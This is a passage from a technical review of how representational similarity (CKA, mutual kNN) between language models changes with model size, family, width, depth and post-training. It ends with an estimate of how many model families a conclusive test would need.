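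Murphy and Brostow resampled models instead. This means drawing 23 models at random from the 23, allowing repeats, and fitting the slope to the pairs among them. After many repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the slopes is the interval. A model that is atypical by chance appears in some draws and not in others, so the interval reflects its influence. Another option is a mixed-effects regression, which can include a separate adjustment for each model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* used one to relate the similarity of models to their behaviour.

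Resampling individual models still treats the seven Pythia models as separate evidence, although they share a design and a training text. For a forecast about a new family, the families are the more relevant units, and there are only five. With so few, a 95% interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96. The families also seem to differ in slope. For mutual kNN, the steepest was five times the shallowest.

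Even the families are not fully independent, because developers train on much of the same web text. Usama and Chang cite earlier work that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of alignment. Some developers also train models on the output of other models deliberately, through distillation, while others may do so unintentionally by collecting web pages that a model wrote. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral.

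Shared text of this kind could make newer models more alike regardless of their size. Resampling the models can't detect this problem, because every sample contains models that learned from the same sources.

### What else changes with size

Larger models tend to be newer, wider and trained on more text with better methods. If any of these differences raises alignment, a plot of alignment against size will slope upwards even if parameter count itself has no effect.

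A trend in pooled data can even have the opposite sign to the trend within each model family. Suppose we measure how well four models align with a fixed reference model.

| Family | Parameters | Alignment with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.1 billion | 0.62 |
| Older | 1 billion | 0.60 |
| Newer | 10 billion | 0.72 |
| Newer | 100 billion | 0.70 |

Alignment falls by 0.02 per tenfold increase in size within each family, yet a line fitted through all four points rises by 0.036. The line rises because the newer family contains the larger models and scores higher for some other reason, such as better data. Murphy and Brostow guard against mistaking this difference between families for an effect of size by giving each family its own starting level in their regression.

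Pooling can also hide a trend. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* found that model size had only a weak effect on how tree-like the distances between a prompt's tokens were. But among the models specialised in mathematics, these distances were less tree-like in the 7-billion-parameter version than in the smaller one for every type of prompt. The study recommends reporting any effect of size together with the model family, prompt type and layer.

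#### Width and depth within Pythia

Comparing models within a family removes differences between recipes, but not those between width and depth. Pythia has an irregularity that helps here. As *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) points out, the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the models just below and above it in size. The study left this model out of its comparisons across sizes, partly for that reason. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) instead grouped Pythia models of equal depth to isolate the effect of width. Together, the two studies point to these comparisons:

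| Pythia models | Layers | Width | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 31 and 70 million | 6 | 128, 256 and 512 | Width |
| 410 million and 1.4 billion | 24 | 1,024 and 2,048 | Width |
| 1 and 1.4 billion | 16 and 24 | 2,048 | Depth |
| 2.8 and 6.9 billion | 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 | Width |

If alignment rose in the three comparisons of width but not in the comparison of depth, a forecaster should extrapolate from width rather than parameter count. A deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters would then get different forecasts.

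#### Three designs, one training text

In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of released models generally can't separate the effects of architecture from those of data, training recipe and size. They reduced this problem by comparing three model families trained on the same text, split into the same tokens. Pythia uses attention, which lets a model access every earlier token directly. Mamba and RWKV-4 instead compress the earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. The models range from 70 million to about 3 billion parameters.

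Mutual kNN scores between model families rose with model size in all three pairings, with rank correlations of 0.57, 0.87 and 0.51. The highest scores were above 0.7, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues used the score from the best-matching pair of layers, which favours deeper models, but for mutual kNN that effect is far too small to explain such high scores. The 74 model pairs appear to come from only 15 models, so the result is less certain than it would be with 74 independent pairs.

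This is some of the best evidence that more parameters can raise alignment when the text stays the same. The best earlier evidence of this kind for language models concerned their outputs. But the new data stop at about 3 billion parameters, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the shape of the rise. It equals 1 for any curve that always goes up, even one that is about to level off.

### Small models may differ in kind

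A trend among small models is a poor guide to large ones if something else about the models changes with size. Xu reported such a change between small and large Pythia models in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026).

Xu tested whether the distances between inputs at each layer reflect the directions that a model's output matrix uses to score possible next tokens, and compared the results with those for random sets of directions of the same size. The distances reflected the output matrix's directions in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and in three models from other families. At the best layer, the match was 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random level.

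In models with a width of 1,024 or less, this organisation gradually disappeared from the late layers during training, even as the models' predictions kept improving. It persisted in models with a width of 2,048 or more. Xu traced the disappearance to a few dominant directions that moved away from the directions that the output matrix reads. When Xu removed these dominant directions, the organisation reappeared, so it had only been masked.

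Within Pythia, the change falls between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Greater depth can't explain it, since the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers. Murphy and Brostow saw CKA level off at roughly the same size, and the two findings may be connected. CKA depends largely on the dominant directions. If these drift differently in each narrow model, narrow models will score low with one another, and scores will rise until the models are wide enough. The rise below 1 billion parameters would then reflect a defect that small models lose as they grow, and we couldn't use it to predict what happens at 70 billion. This is conjecture, and Murphy and Brostow measured the directions that promote words, not the ordinary activations that Xu studied.

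Xu's finding now needs more caution because the main text of a November 2026 revision no longer contrasts small and large models. The revision, retitled *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), studies seven Pythia models, two Qwen3 models and one Llama model. It doesn't say the earlier result was wrong, but a difference in kind between small and large models is best treated as a hypothesis until someone repeats the test in other families.

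The new version also raises a problem for alignment scores. Xu changed a model's last vector along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. In all ten models, these changes moved the token scores less overall than random changes of equal length did, but altered the model's prediction several times as much. After "She poured the milk into the", a tiny shift can decide between "cup" and "glass". So two models could score high on CKA and still differ in the small details that determine their next word, although Xu did not test CKA.

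#### Other signs of a break, and of continuity

The smallest Pythia models sometimes behave differently from the larger ones. On the task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Pythia-70M scored 30% to 67% accuracy, while four larger models, starting at 160 million parameters, all scored at least 92.9%. Pythia-70M also differed on several other measurements. If a trend line starts at 70 million parameters, much of its slope may come from a model that can't do the task reliably.

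Some effects appear only in larger models. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) found a link between the curvature of representations and their similarity to brain activity, but the link was consistent only in larger models such as Pythia-1B. The paper suggests that noise hides it in smaller models, so they may have the link too. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) makes the stronger claim that scale reorganises how models represent reasoning rather than just adding knowledge.

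Other patterns hold across a wide range of sizes. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion all went through the same three phases during pretraining, so a researcher could have identified these phases by studying only the smallest models. The models' representations first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread out over many before a third phase began.

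It helps to make a prediction before looking at the models used to test it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) fitted a relation between how well Pythia models predict text and how closely they match human completions, then applied it without refitting to five OLMo checkpoints and five other models. A forecaster could likewise fit an alignment trend on models below 3 billion parameters and test it at 7, 14 and 32 billion before relying on it at 70 billion.

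### How later training changes alignment

Most of the trends above come from base models. The models people use have usually also gone through instruction tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning. In theory, this extra training could make them less alike.

Direct measurements so far show that reinforcement learning changes a model's representations of fixed text little. *PRISM* (2026) compared three models before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 prompts each from an encyclopedia, general web text and school mathematics. CKA between the two versions of each model was above 0.998 at every layer.

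This limits how much reinforcement learning can have changed those models' alignment with others. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two similarity tables, and 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6°. If a model had a CKA of 0.78 with another developer's model, an angle of 38.7°, a change of 3.6° could move the score to anywhere between 0.74 and 0.82. A shift of 0.04 is small, but it is nearly as large as the rise expected from a tenfold increase in size. The three models may also have had much less reinforcement learning than models whose developers use as much compute for it as for pretraining.

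Nearly all the alignment studies described here use fixed text, and their results may also not hold when models write their own answers. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), instruction-tuned models reading text from elsewhere used similar directions to their base models for seven of eight features, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74. When they read text they were writing themselves, the similarities were negative for every feature, from −0.06 to −0.38. The overall shape of the representations changed little, so a score that ignores rotation might miss the difference.

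Other studies also suggest that common structure survives later training:

- *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how five models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters handle the agreement of subject and verb in different languages. Instruction tuning did not consistently raise or lower the similarity between languages.
- *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found moderate to high CKA between most pairs of instruction-tuned models. It suggests that instruction tuning makes the scores more variable, but offers this only as a hypothesis.
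- Murphy and Brostow extracted directions for seven personality traits from four instruction-tuned models and carried them from one model to another with a rotation fitted on ordinary words. The rotated directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own, with an interval of 38% to 78%.

The transfer of traits is the most informative of these results because it involves fully trained models from four developers. But it covers only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Murphy and Brostow did not repeat it with the base models, so it can't show whether later training made the models more or less alike.

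A better test would measure two developers' models at every stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026), which argues that later training changes how models read out what they represent, lists public checkpoints for each stage of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and Apertus 1.5 with 8 billion. Three versions of OLMo 3 also start from the same base model: one tuned for reasoning, one tuned for conversation, and one trained with reinforcement learning but no instruction tuning. Comparing all three with Apertus would show which kind of training makes a model's representations less like those of other models.

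### What small models can and cannot show

Small models are best suited to questions whose answers don't depend on extrapolation:

- **Causes.** Researchers can change one factor and retrain, as they did with the amount of text in the Goldfish models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* used 108 small models to test whether performance declines late in training because the output matrix makes use of too few dimensions. The two often occur together, but some models with few dimensions did not decline, so this is not the cause.
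- **Flaws in scores.** If a score rises with width for unrelated vectors, it is a poor measure at any size. Shi and colleagues trained two simple theoretical models thousands of times to learn which kinds of agreement come back reliably from run to run. Nobody could afford that with large models.
- **Counterexamples.** A single exception refutes a universal claim. One such claim is that models with similar representations have similar abilities. At about 2.8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that Pythia could retrieve a fact from early in a long text 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV-4 never. Across their 74 pairs, the more closely aligned models tended to differ more in this ability, even after adjusting for size.
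- **Shared structure.** Models with 125 million parameters can already exchange facts after a rotation, so great size is not necessary for a common structure.

Other questions require large models:

- **The slope beyond the measured range.** No amount of precision below 3 billion parameters shows whether the same slope holds at 70 billion.
- **The height of a ceiling.** A curve gives little sign of levelling off until it starts to bend, so small models can reveal a ceiling only if they come close to it themselves.
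- **Concepts that only large models have.** If small models can't tell a valid proof from a subtly flawed one, the way they arrange proofs says nothing about whether large models arrange them alike.

### How many families would settle it

The interval around the published slope gives a rough estimate of the noise. Given the sizes of the 23 models, it implies that factors other than family and size shift all of a model's CKA scores together, with a standard deviation of about 0.021.

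Suppose researchers find F families that each include a model with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. They average CKA over all pairs of the small models, do the same for the large ones, and subtract. By the formula for model effects above, the standard error of the difference is about

0.021 × √(8/F).

The table shows how many families would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level.

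| True slope per tenfold increase | Rise from 3 to 70 billion | Families needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.12 | 5 |
| 0.052 | 0.07 | 8 |
| 0.022 | 0.03 | 33 |

A plateau is harder to establish than a rise, because a measured rise of zero is always consistent with a small true rise. With eight model families, the interval around a measured rise of zero would run from about −0.05 to 0.05. That would rule out the straight-line forecast of 0.07, but not a rise half that size.

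Researchers need a third model size to show that growth in alignment has slowed. Models with 130 million, 3 billion and 70 billion parameters would be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so researchers could compare the rise in alignment over the lower half with the rise over the upper half. This is noisier than comparing two sizes because it combines three measurements and counts the middle one twice. If alignment rose by 0.07 in the lower half and not at all in the upper half, they would need about 19 families to detect the difference. Adding another size in each half would help to locate where growth slows but would reduce the number of families needed only to 18, so adding families is more useful than adding sizes per family.

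Mutual kNN is easier to test because its slope is larger relative to the noise. A slope of 0.068 per tenfold increase in parameters implies a rise of 0.09 from 3 to 70 billion parameters, which a test with about five model families could detect.

All these numbers assume that the families are independent. The more developers share data or learn from each other's models, the more families the test needs. At present, even five independent families would be hard to find. With four, such as Llama, Qwen2.5, K2-V2 and Apertus, a measured rise in CKA of exactly 0.07 would have an interval from about −0.02 to 0.16, which includes the values predicted by both the straight line and the plateau.
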